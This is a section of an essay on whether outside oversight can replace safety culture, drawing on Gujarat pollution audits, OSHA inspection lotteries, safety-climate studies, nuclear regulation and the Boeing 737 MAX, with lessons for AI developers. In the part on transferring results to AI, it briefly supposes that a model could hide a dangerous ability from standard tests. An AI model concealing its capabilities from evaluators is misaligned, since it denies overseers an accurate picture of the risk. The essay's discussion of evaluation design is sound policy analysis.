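During the same period, the researchers also tested whether more frequent government inspections would help. A lottery assigned extra inspections to half of 960 plants, which included the 473 in the audit trial. The officials who decided on punishments did not know which plants were in which group, so they had no reason to treat an extra inspection differently from an ordinary one.

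The extra visits had little effect. Among plants that did not also receive a reminder letter (described below), they changed average pollution by less than 0.02 standard deviations and raised the share of readings within the limit by about 2.5 percentage points, from 59.5% (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, supplement). Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. A separate check gave weak evidence that a few plants close to the limit moved below it.

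In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) argue that the extra inspections did little because the regulator had already been sending inspectors where they were most useful. Half the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while the plants that the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The extra visits were assigned by lottery, so many went to plants that the regulator had sensibly left alone. In the researchers' simulations, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

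The regulator could be persistent with a plant it was worried about. In one case, inspectors visited in September 2008, and the regulator ordered the plant to close in January 2009. The plant installed pollution equipment about two weeks later. After two more inspections, the regulator issued a second closure order in May. The plant then changed its production process, and the regulator allowed it to operate again in June. The whole process took nine months, which may be tolerable for wastewater but would be far too slow for a hazard that could cause a disaster within days.

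The simulations assume that the regulator has some idea whom to suspect. Even in Gujarat, the regulator's information about pollution was poor, and the researchers thought that better monitoring would reduce emissions. In the two Indian trials, more visits achieved little when the regulator already knew roughly which plants were worst, while more truthful measurement led the worst plants to change. A government with a limited budget for overseeing a hazardous industry might therefore gain more from improving its information than from adding inspections.

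The researchers also sent some plants a letter reminding them of their legal obligations, but it had no significant effect on pollution or compliance. Plants had little time to react because the letter went out shortly before the final measurements. Still, the result does not support the idea that a reminder of duty is enough.

### Random safety inspections in the United States

American evidence on inspections is more favourable, and it concerns injuries to workers, which are closer to what people usually mean by safety. California's workplace safety regulator selected some workplaces for inspection at random. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. The inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers'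 compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives. The researchers found no harm to sales, credit ratings, employment or wages.

The same three researchers later studied a much larger federal programme. Between 2001 and 2010, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose by lottery which of the country's most dangerous workplaces to inspect, typically those with two to four times the average injury rate. Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Workplaces that OSHA selected had 3% fewer serious injuries (those that kept someone off work) over the year of inspection and the next three. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the selected workplaces, and the estimated reduction at those they inspected was 4%, or 0.8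 injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, so Arnold Ventures called the finding highly suggestive rather than strong evidence.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives a larger estimate for the programme: 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, or 9%. The longer period may explain part of the gap. The lower estimate also didn't adjust for the 24% of unselected workplaces that OSHA inspected anyway in the following three years, which would have made inspections look less effective than they were. An inspection at a dangerous workplace probably prevents between a few percent and a tenth of its serious injuries. That is still cheap for the government. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per serious injury prevented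 on the lower estimate and $1,400 on the higher one.

Unlike the regulator in Gujarat, OSHA could have targeted its inspections better. Johnson and colleagues estimated that it could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. They estimated that inspecting the workplaces where it expected the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many. An inspection's effect depends heavily on where the inspector goes, which is another reason not to treat any one of these percentages as the effect of inspections in general.

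These trials measure only the effect of an additional inspection, so a reduction of 3% to 9% neither confirms nor refutes the second premise, that outside control was the main cause of safety in other industries. The workplaces that OSHA did not select were subject to the same laws and fines, and their managers knew that an inspector might come the following year. If that threat makes every workplace safer, comparing the two groups will not show it. To measure that effect, a government would have to exempt half of an industry from safety law by lottery, which no decent government would do. The case for the second premise therefore has to rest on weaker evidence, such as comparisons between countries or before and after a new law.

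The American results also don't test the third premise, because injury counts can't show why injuries fell. An inspector may have made a sawmill install a blade guard, which works whether or not anyone there cares about safety. Or the inspector may have alarmed the sawmill's managers into listening when workers report near misses.

### An experiment on how supervisors talk

Researchers have also run randomised trials of the rival approach, which tries to change a workplace's habits directly. In *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate and Performance Improvement*, Zohar and Polachek (2014) asked workers what their supervisor had talked about in their most recent conversation. Randomly chosen supervisors then had two individual feedback sessions on how far they brought safety into everyday talk about getting the work done, while the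 other supervisors had none. Teams whose supervisors received feedback later reported safer behaviour and a better safety climate (workers' shared sense of how much safety matters to their bosses). Their scores in separate safety audits also rose, while the comparison teams' scores did not change.

So an organisation can improve some of its safety habits cheaply, without a threat of punishment. But the trial measured questionnaire answers and audit scores, which matter only so far as they predict accidents. A trial like this also needs an employer willing to let researchers question its workers and coach its supervisors, and a company that does not care about safety has little reason to agree. The results are therefore more useful for improving willing firms than for deciding what to do about unwilling ones.

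None of these trials varied both safety culture and outside control. The best test of the third premise would randomly assign plants to stricter audits, coaching for supervisors, both, or neither. The results would support the premise if audits worked just as well without coaching, but would support Manheim's view that outside checks need people who care if audits worked only with coaching. The Gujarat research combined two treatments in this way, with about 120 plants in each combination of old or new audit rules and ordinary or extra inspections, but both treatments were forms of outside control.

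A cheaper version would survey workers about their firm's safety climate before a lottery assigned the inspectors, then check whether inspections helped less at firms with poor scores. Those firms might differ in other ways, such as having less money, so this would be weaker evidence than a full experiment. It would still test the third premise far more directly than measuring an average effect across careful and careless firms.

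### How far the results carry over to AI

These experiments worked because the harms were common and easy to count. Even with 13,251 workplaces, the 3% fall in injuries in the main federal analysis was just short of statistically significant. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and the catastrophes people fear from them have not happened and may happen only once. Randomly assigning oversight among so few companies could not show whether it had cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%.

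Governments could still run experiments on the evaluators. A second team could repeat a random sample of the tests on the same version of a model to check whether evaluators report differently when the developer chooses and pays them. With many tests of many models, this might show within a year or two whether the Gujarat result on honest reporting holds for AI.

The main problem in Gujarat was getting auditors to report honestly, because everyone agreed on how to measure pollution. The colleges that did the back-checks used the same methods as the auditors, so a large gap between their readings usually meant that the auditor had made up the reading. In AI, the test itself may be wrong. If a model can hide a dangerous ability from a standard test, a back-check that repeats the test will miss it too.

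## Studies of safety culture, and nuclear regulators who inspect it

Coaching supervisors improved workers' answers to safety questionnaires, but better answers matter only if they go with fewer accidents. The argument about replacement also depends on this, because if safety culture made no difference to accidents, it would provide no protection for regulators and outside evaluators to replace.

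### Whether survey scores predict accidents

Researchers usually survey workers about safety climate, which is easier to measure than culture. Christian and colleagues (2009) combined 90 studies of workplace safety in a meta-analysis. Across about 27,600 workers, the correlation between a worker's view of the climate and that worker's accidents was −0.14. (Zero would mean no relationship, and −1 would mean a perfect linear relationship in which accidents fell as scores rose.) Across 421 work groups and organisations, the correlation between a group's shared view and its accidents was −0.39. Climate scores therefore accounted for about 2% of the variation in accidents between individuals and 15% of the variation between groups. Part of the gap may be due to luck, which strongly affects whether a particular worker gets hurt but partly evens out over a group.

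The group correlation was −0.42 when the accident figures came from medical or official records, and only −0.21 in the two studies where workers reported their own accidents. So the result doesn't seem to come from disgruntled workers who both criticise their bosses and report more injuries.

Christian and colleagues also found that groups with a better safety climate followed required procedures more (a correlation of 0.40), but the link was stronger for voluntary acts such as helping colleagues, speaking up and whistleblowing (0.59). The margins of error overlapped, and many workers rated themselves. If the difference is real, safety culture matters most for the behaviour that inspectors find hardest to require.

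Many researchers surveyed workers and then counted injuries from before the survey, so the injuries may have caused the bad scores. If a machine crushes someone's hand in March, for example, her colleagues may say in June that management doesn't care about safety. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) separated the two directions in *Safety Climate and Injuries*. Past injuries correlated with a group's climate score at −0.29, and climate scores correlated with later injuries at −0.24.

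The difference between the two correlations is not enough to conclude that workers' answers mostly reflect past accidents. Beus and colleagues called it "very small", and it rests on about ten sets of results in each direction. Still, some of the −0.39 probably does reflect workers reacting to accidents. A correlation of −0.24 corresponds to only 6% of the variation in injuries, and results varied so much that safety climate may not predict injuries at all in some workplaces.

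Workers' belief that management was committed to safety predicted later injuries more consistently than the overall questionnaire score did, with a correlation of −0.30. Past injuries predicted this belief less strongly (−0.22), which fits the idea that managers' priorities affect who gets hurt. The overall score predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over longer periods, so a regulator could not survey a company once and rely on the answers for years.

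Unreported injuries could bias the figures the other way. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that workers may leave up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses unreported, partly because they fear punishment. A firm that punishes workers for reporting injuries can record few of them, which would make a bad culture seem less harmful than it is.

*How Is Safety Climate Formed* (He et al., 2019) cites several meta-analyses in calling safety climate a "robust predictor" of safety outcomes. For injuries, "modest predictor" seems more accurate. The correlation also may not be causal, even when climate is surveyed before injuries are counted, because a rich firm can afford both newer machines and managers with time for safety. But most of the workplaces studied were presumably already subject to safety laws, so if even part of the correlation is causal, those laws had not made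 culture irrelevant.

Workplace injuries are also a poor guide to disasters, since a plant with few injuries can still have a neglected reactor. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, addressed the question more directly by comparing a staff survey at 63 US nuclear sites with the sites' performance. Sites with better survey scores tended to perform better on several measures. None had a meltdown, so the researchers could relate culture only to lesser problems. Two of the researchers worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the third for the industry's own safety body, and both organizations had already committed themselves to safety culture. The result shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but it would be more convincing if outsiders repeated it.

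### Organisations that rarely fail

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Other researchers responded by studying nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and power grids that seemed to avoid such accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations.

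*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises research on high-reliability organisations. Staff at these organisations study every near miss and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They invite competing explanations of an odd event, and a small group always keeps track of what the whole system is doing. Teams practise improvising, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations.

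These studies make safety culture easier to picture, but they are weak evidence that it prevents disasters. The researchers picked organisations because they had done well, so nobody knows how many others had the same habits and failed. Nuclear plants also had government regulators, so it is hard to credit their record to culture alone.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a way to reconcile the two camps. A good safety record makes people complacent, and their daily practice drifts from the written procedure. The drift causes no trouble for years, until an unusual event requires the procedure that nobody follows any more. On this account, a safety culture weakens unless someone maintains it. Outsiders could help maintain it if they notice the drift before the staff do.

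### How nuclear regulators look at culture

The NRC stations its own inspectors at each nuclear plant. These resident inspectors walk around the site, attend meetings and read maintenance records, but they work for the government. The NRC reassigns them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the plant.

In June 2011 the NRC issued a policy statement that set out the traits of a good safety culture, such as a questioning attitude and an environment where people feel free to raise concerns. Lochbaum, a critic of the agency writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, complained in *NRC and Safety Culture* (2014) that the NRC had stressed the importance of a positive safety culture in the statement but had not required plants to have one.

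The complaint is accurate, but a legal duty to have a questioning attitude would be hard to enforce. The NRC instead looks for the effects of a bad culture. Suppose an inspector finds a valve in the wrong position and learns that the crew skipped a check because they were behind schedule. She records the valve as a violation and also notes the habit that led to it. If the same habit keeps contributing to unrelated violations, the NRC can treat it as a separate problem. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight of Safety Culture* (Morrow, Thompson and colleagues, 2014) lists such "cross-cutting" issues among the agency's tools, along with the tracking of staff complaints and culture assessments that become more demanding as a plant's performance worsens. Federal rules also forbid plants to punish workers for raising safety concerns, and such punishment is much easier to prove than the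 lack of a questioning attitude.

The NRC has repeatedly used these powers to restore a positive safety culture at nuclear plants, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017). The group also criticises the NRC because surveys show that too many of its own employees fear reprisals for speaking up. A regulator depends as much as a power company does on employees who report bad news, so relying on inspectors moves part of the need for a safety culture from the company to the regulator.

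### The industry's own inspectors

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island showed that an accident at one plant could threaten the whole industry. About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes experienced staff from other companies to watch a plant's staff work for weeks. Team members who run reactors themselves can recognise a sloppy control room even when its paperwork is in order.

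The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't fine a plant or close it. It gives each plant a confidential grade and reports the result to the chief executive, who has to face the heads of the other companies at an annual meeting. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums. Shavell pointed out that insurers often can't observe how well a plant trains its operators, a problem that INPO's reviewers partly solve.

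Peer pressure has limits even in the nuclear industry. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting it to change. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the chief executive left. INPO may have understood the plant's culture better than the NRC did, but the company acted only after the NRC had shut the plant down.

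### Davis-Besse

In January 2002, Sorensen, an adviser to the NRC, surveyed the research on safety culture and reported a "widespread belief" that it was important to safe operation. Two months later, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acid from the cooling water had leaked through cracks and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed for the purpose, still held back the reactor's high-pressure water.

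The owner, FirstEnergy, had missed or explained away several warnings. Staff had seen rust-coloured deposits on the lid in 2000 and restarted the reactor without removing them all. Rust was clogging the building's air filters within days, when they should have lasted weeks. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) names Davis-Besse as a plant where workers' reluctance to raise concerns contributed to severe safety problems.

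The Davis-Besse nuclear plant already had most of the outside controls that people now propose for AI developers. It had a licence it could lose, resident inspectors and regular INPO reviews, but none of these caught the corrosion while it grew. When similar plants turned out to have cracks, NRC staff drafted an order requiring Davis-Besse to shut down for inspection by the end of 2001. FirstEnergy objected, and the agency let the reactor run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the wish to spare the company expense had strongly influenced the decision. In 2004 the US Government Accountability Office concluded that the agency's inspections and assessments had given it an inaccurate and incomplete picture of the plant.

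This is strong evidence against full replacement, at least by the kind of oversight that American reactors had. The NRC missed much of what careless staff had missed, as an evaluator who depends on a developer's records can. Risk calculations can have the same weakness. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) note in *Affirmative safety* that US reactor designs must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Such estimates tend to assume proper maintenance, which the equipment at Davis-Besse had not received.

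But outside regulation also helped to prevent a disaster. The workers found the hole during inspections and repairs that followed the NRC's demand for information about cracks. The agency then kept the reactor closed for about two years while FirstEnergy replaced managers, surveyed staff and tried to show that people could speak up. The NRC allowed the restart in 2004 but required yearly independent assessments, including of safety culture, for five years. Few regulators have gone further in trying to force a company to improve its safety culture. The NRC could apply this pressure because FirstEnergy lost money every day the reactor stood idle.

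### Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut off the power that cooled its reactors, and three melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which reported in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

The commission also found that the main regulator sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. By 2006 both the regulator and TEPCO knew that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cause a total loss of power, yet the regulator didn't make the company act. In the 1990s, when another government safety body considered whether plants should prepare for long power failures, it asked the operators to help explain why they didn't need to. The regulator also knew of measures the United States had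 adopted after the attacks of September 2001 to keep reactors cool in an emergency, but didn't pass them on to the operators. The commission thought these measures might have prevented the accident.

This is capture, the drift of a regulator towards the interests of the firm it oversees. It is partly fair to object that Japan had outside control in name only, so its failure is weak evidence against effective oversight. But a government has to know in advance whether its own oversight is effective, and Japan's licences, inspections and specialised agency would have looked, from a distance, much like those of a country where it was. The commission also described a reluctance to question authority in both the firm and the regulator, and a shared habit of that kind tends to make both miss the same dangers.

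### When owners wanted profit

People who worry about a company's character often worry most about its pursuit of profit. This concern arose when American utilities whose prices the government set sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers, and some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not, and found that safety improved after the sales. The sold reactors also generated more electricity.

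Meltdowns are too rare to count, so studies like this use lesser problems. The cautious conclusion is that, under the NRC's supervision, safety did not get worse on the things Hausman could measure. Even that is evidence against the view that a stronger profit motive inevitably makes a dangerous business more dangerous.

The result still doesn't show that outside control works on firms with poor safety cultures. A firm can seek profit without being careless, and some buyers may have managed reactors better than the sellers had. A reactor that breaks down also earns nothing until it restarts, which gives a profit-seeking owner a reason to maintain it. AI developers have less of this incentive. They can keep selling a model while a strange test result remains unexplained, unless a regulator can stop them.

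### Whether a regulator can produce a safety culture

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw lessons for AI from disasters including Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) Unlike Yudkowsky, they reject the focus on catastrophe from hypothetical future AI, but they share his suspicion of procedures that only give the appearance of safety. They describe some audits and documentation of AI models as rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk.

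They are just as wary of treating culture as the fix. They warn that engineers tend to think of culture as something an organisation can install, like an operating system. In their description, culture is what makes an action acceptable, such as a junior pilot overruling a senior one. Whether the junior pilot prevails depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a loss now to avoid a catastrophe later. Before the Challenger launch, a few engineers repeatedly warned about the cold, but nobody with the power to stop the launch did so. Appointing an official critic may not help either, since experiments on teams have found that devil's advocates achieve little when colleagues know they are playing a part.

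This is a good argument against a law that tells AI developers to run culture workshops and appoint a designated sceptic, but a weaker one against all regulation that tries to produce a safety culture. At Davis-Besse, the NRC made the old way of working unaffordable and left the company to find managers who would run the plant differently, rather than installing a culture itself. That changes who has power and what effect a warning can have, and Kroll and colleagues think these two things determine safety.

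Nuclear experience suggests that outsiders can push a company towards a better safety culture when they see its daily work and can stop it from earning money. But most of the evidence comes from individual plants, with no comparison group to show what would have happened otherwise. The NRC's researchers don't seem to have a settled account of how the process works. In a literature review for the agency, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory called for more attention to how organisations create, maintain and strengthen their safety cultures.

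AI developers would also be harder to pressure in this way. INPO's founders were mostly regional monopolies that lost little by showing each other their mistakes, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and would be revealing valuable secrets to rivals. They do share the fear that led to INPO's founding, that one company's disaster would bring harsh rules on everyone. But INPO was founded after an accident that released little radiation, and AI developers cannot count on their first serious accident doing so little harm.

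Wasil and colleagues propose requiring AI developers to show regulators that their risks are acceptably low, with safety culture as one kind of evidence. A regulator would learn very little from a policy document or a single staff survey, and would do better to ask what happened to the last few employees who tried to delay a release and check their accounts against the company's records.

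## Certification and delegation in aviation

Reactor meltdowns are too rare to show a trend, but airliners have crashed often enough for researchers to measure one. Worldwide, about one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, according to research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra described in MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. The risk has roughly halved every decade, which strongly supports the first premise, that other hazardous industries became safe.

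IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board in 2025, compared with five-year averages of six and 198. One Air India crash caused 241 of the 2025 deaths, so longer periods are more informative. Airlines had one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

The second premise, that outside control was the main cause, is harder to establish. Barnett suggests several causes, including collision-avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. These causes overlap. For example, engineers invented collision-avoidance equipment, but Congress made airlines install it after two aircraft collided over Cerritos, California,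 in 1986.

Comparisons between countries support the same conclusion but don't prove it. In 2018–2022, passengers in the least safe of Barnett's three groups of countries faced 36.5 times the risk per boarding of those in the safest group. Some countries in the least safe group have weak oversight. IATA found that African states had properly completed only 19% of the accident reports they owed under an international convention, compared with 78% in North America. But countries with weak regulators often have worse airports too, which may explain part of the difference in risk.

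Airlines registered under IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, while other airlines had 2.55. Careful airlines are probably more willing to undergo an audit, so the gap may reflect their care as much as the auditors' work.

### How outsiders control aviation

A manufacturer needs three kinds of approval from the FAA. A type certificate confirms that a design meets the safety rules, and a production certificate confirms that the factory can repeatedly build aircraft to that design. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly. If a danger appears later, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair an aircraft or to change how pilots fly it. The agency can also ground every aircraft of that type.

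The NTSB works out why an accident happened and recommends changes, but it cannot make rules or fine anyone. Because it is separate from the FAA, it can blame the regulator as well as the airline.

Investigators learn from crashes, but near misses are far more common and usually leave no wreckage to examine. In 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early on the way to Washington and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

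The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots and others report mistakes in confidence. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

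Protecting pilots who report their own mistakes is probably aviation's best example of regulation that produces a safety culture. The government could not observe most near misses, so it made them safer to report. A selfish pilot might report a mistake that someone else had noticed, to protect her licence. If nobody else noticed, the system depends on her caring whether another crew makes the same mistake and crashes.

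The FAA similarly waives fines for manufacturers that promptly report and fix inadvertent violations. In 2021–2023 the agency handled nearly 1,100 cases of Boeing breaking production rules. Boeing itself disclosed about 63% of them, according to *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the US Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General. The waiver gives even a company that doesn't care about safety a reason to report violations it knows about, but much less reason to look for others.

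### Why manufacturers' employees certify aircraft

The FAA also lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work. Under a programme that began in 2009, a unit of Boeing employees inspects aircraft and issues certificates. Boeing pays them, but they legally represent the FAA in this work.

The case for delegation is that manufacturers have far more engineers than the regulator and understand their own designs better. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a travel blog post that defends the practice, puts the FAA's certification engineers at roughly 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more. Delegating routine work should free the government's engineers to study new or dangerous features, but they often have to learn from the manufacturer which features those are.

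Boeing's delegated staff have a conflict of interest much like that of the auditors in Gujarat, who reported falsely when the polluting factories chose and paid them. FAA policy requires Boeing to give the delegated staff enough time and authority to work without pressure, but they still depend on the company for their salaries.

This complicates the use of aviation as a model of government oversight. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in *Public vs Private Bodies* and found public bodies heavily involved in aviation at every step, from designing the audit to judging the evidence. That is the legal arrangement, but at Boeing the person judging the evidence for the government was often a Boeing employee. The 737 MAX also shows the harm that can result when a regulator has too few specialists. Stein and colleagues want government bodies to take a direct part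 in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, and estimate that large jurisdictions may need hundreds of staff.

### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a more fuel-efficient version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Its larger engines sat in a different position, which affected how it handled. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. This consistency was commercially valuable because it let airlines move their pilots to the new model without simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training.

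MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface on the tail. Boeing first designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, and it activated only on the basis of two kinds of sensor reading. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the stabiliser about four times as far and made it depend on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down when nothing was wrong, and do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

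Several people at Boeing knew part of the danger. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month investigation, describes a Boeing test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond to the flight-control software, MCAS, in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked whether the failure of one sensor could trigger MCAS. The chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

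The person approving the design would have heard all of this in the informed culture that Reason described. Boeing employees also had a reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. In 2013 some of them proposed presenting it as part of an existing system, because regulators might demand more certification work and pilot training for a new one.

The FAA knew less than Boeing did. Boeing did not send it certification documents detailing the more powerful version. Some of the agency's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked those officials to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. Later that year he wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. (A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.)

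### Two crashes and two investigations

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots what to do if the stabiliser moved by itself, but did not name MCAS. In December the agency estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in very similar circumstances, killing 157 people. The United States grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China and many other countries had done so.

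The FAA then commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a review by aviation authorities from several countries. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) summarises the central finding that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved in overseeing it, to assess Boeing's certification plans properly. The panel also found that the agency had assigned too few specialists and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of its delegated staff (Insurance Journal, 2019).

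In 2020 the House committee went further, blaming Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of transparency and accusing the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight" that resulted from capture. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the international panel, which included FAA officials, had already found much the same weaknesses, so the main criticisms do not depend on the Democrats' account.

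Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in less than five months, the regulations were at fault. The Transportation Department's inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, according to airfreight.news' *Watchdog calls FAA oversight still inadequate after reforms*. A company that cares only about compliance will do no more than the process requires, and this process let officials approve an aircraft without knowing how powerful its software had become.

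### The missing bolts

The grounding lasted 20 months, and Boeing redesigned the software. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the aircraft's nose rises too far, and cannot overpower the pilots. The FAA also took back from Boeing the power to issue airworthiness certificates, for the 737 MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022.

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The aircraft was about two months old. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, then closed it without putting back the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing's chief financial officer later admitted that for years the company had "prioritized the movement of the airplane through the factory over getting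 it done right".

The NTSB finished its investigation in 2025 and blamed Boeing for not giving factory workers enough training, guidance and oversight to follow the company's process for removing parts. It also named the FAA's weak oversight as a contributing cause, because the agency had not made Boeing fix repeated failures in that process.

Delegation does not explain this accident, because only FAA employees could issue a 737 MAX's airworthiness certificate when Boeing delivered the aircraft. A government official had therefore approved it with the bolts missing. By the final inspection, the cabin wall covered the place where they should have been. Taking final approval away from Boeing removed a conflict of interest, but it did not let the inspector see what had happened on the factory floor.

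As in Gujarat, more audits were a poor substitute for better information. The DOT Office of Inspector General counted more than 300 audits in three years, when the FAA's own policy required 54. But inspectors rarely came unannounced or outside the weekday first shift, and Boeing could reschedule work without telling them. The inspectors also did not ask for Boeing's data on which areas and shifts at its 787 factory needed the most rework.

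The FAA sometimes received direct evidence of a bad culture and did little in response. When one supplier repeatedly broke the same rules, Boeing attributed the violations to "program mindset institutionalized inertia in the inherited legacy build process mindset". The FAA accepted this explanation at least three times, along with remedies that changed the inspections but did not address the mindset.

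In August 2023, five months before the door-plug accident, FAA managers asked to give Boeing back its power to certify finished aircraft. One of them cited a steady improvement in quality. But the inspector general found that the average number of problems per 737 inspection had risen by nearly three since December 2020. For the 787, the managers had results from only three inspections. Senior officials had not yet approved the request when the accident happened.

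### Attempts to change Boeing's culture

After the crashes, Congress ordered an expert review of safety at manufacturers that certify their own work. The panel read 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted seven surveys and more than 250 interviews, according to AirInsight's *FAA Administrator's report on Boeing*. It reported in February 2024 that senior managers and the rest of the workforce saw the company's safety culture differently, and that employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit to protect its staff, but managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, and the FAA agreed with them all.

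Employees also had reason to doubt that the FAA would protect them. The agency had closed only 14 of the 34 allegations of undue pressure on delegated staff that the inspector general reviewed, and those took an average of 335 days to close.

Since May 2024 the FAA has also required aircraft manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, in which a company looks for hazards and reduces them before they cause accidents. This is management-based regulation, in which the firm writes its own plan and officials judge it. Existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to put their systems into practice.

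Boeing had already agreed to create a safety management system in a 2015 settlement with the FAA. The agency audited it once, in June 2021, and found nothing unsatisfactory. But Boeing handled rule violations on the factory floor in a separate quality system that was not connected to it. A safety management system without information about those violations is close to the hollow plan that critics of management-based regulation fear.

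Boeing has since regained the power to issue airworthiness certificates for its own aircraft. The FAA renewed the company's delegated authority for three years in May 2025, and from that September Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months the two were reporting comparable findings, so the FAA has allowed Boeing to issue the certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft since 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). The FAA has also raised its limit on 737 MAX production from 38 aircraft a month to 47 (Associated Press, *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy*, 2026).

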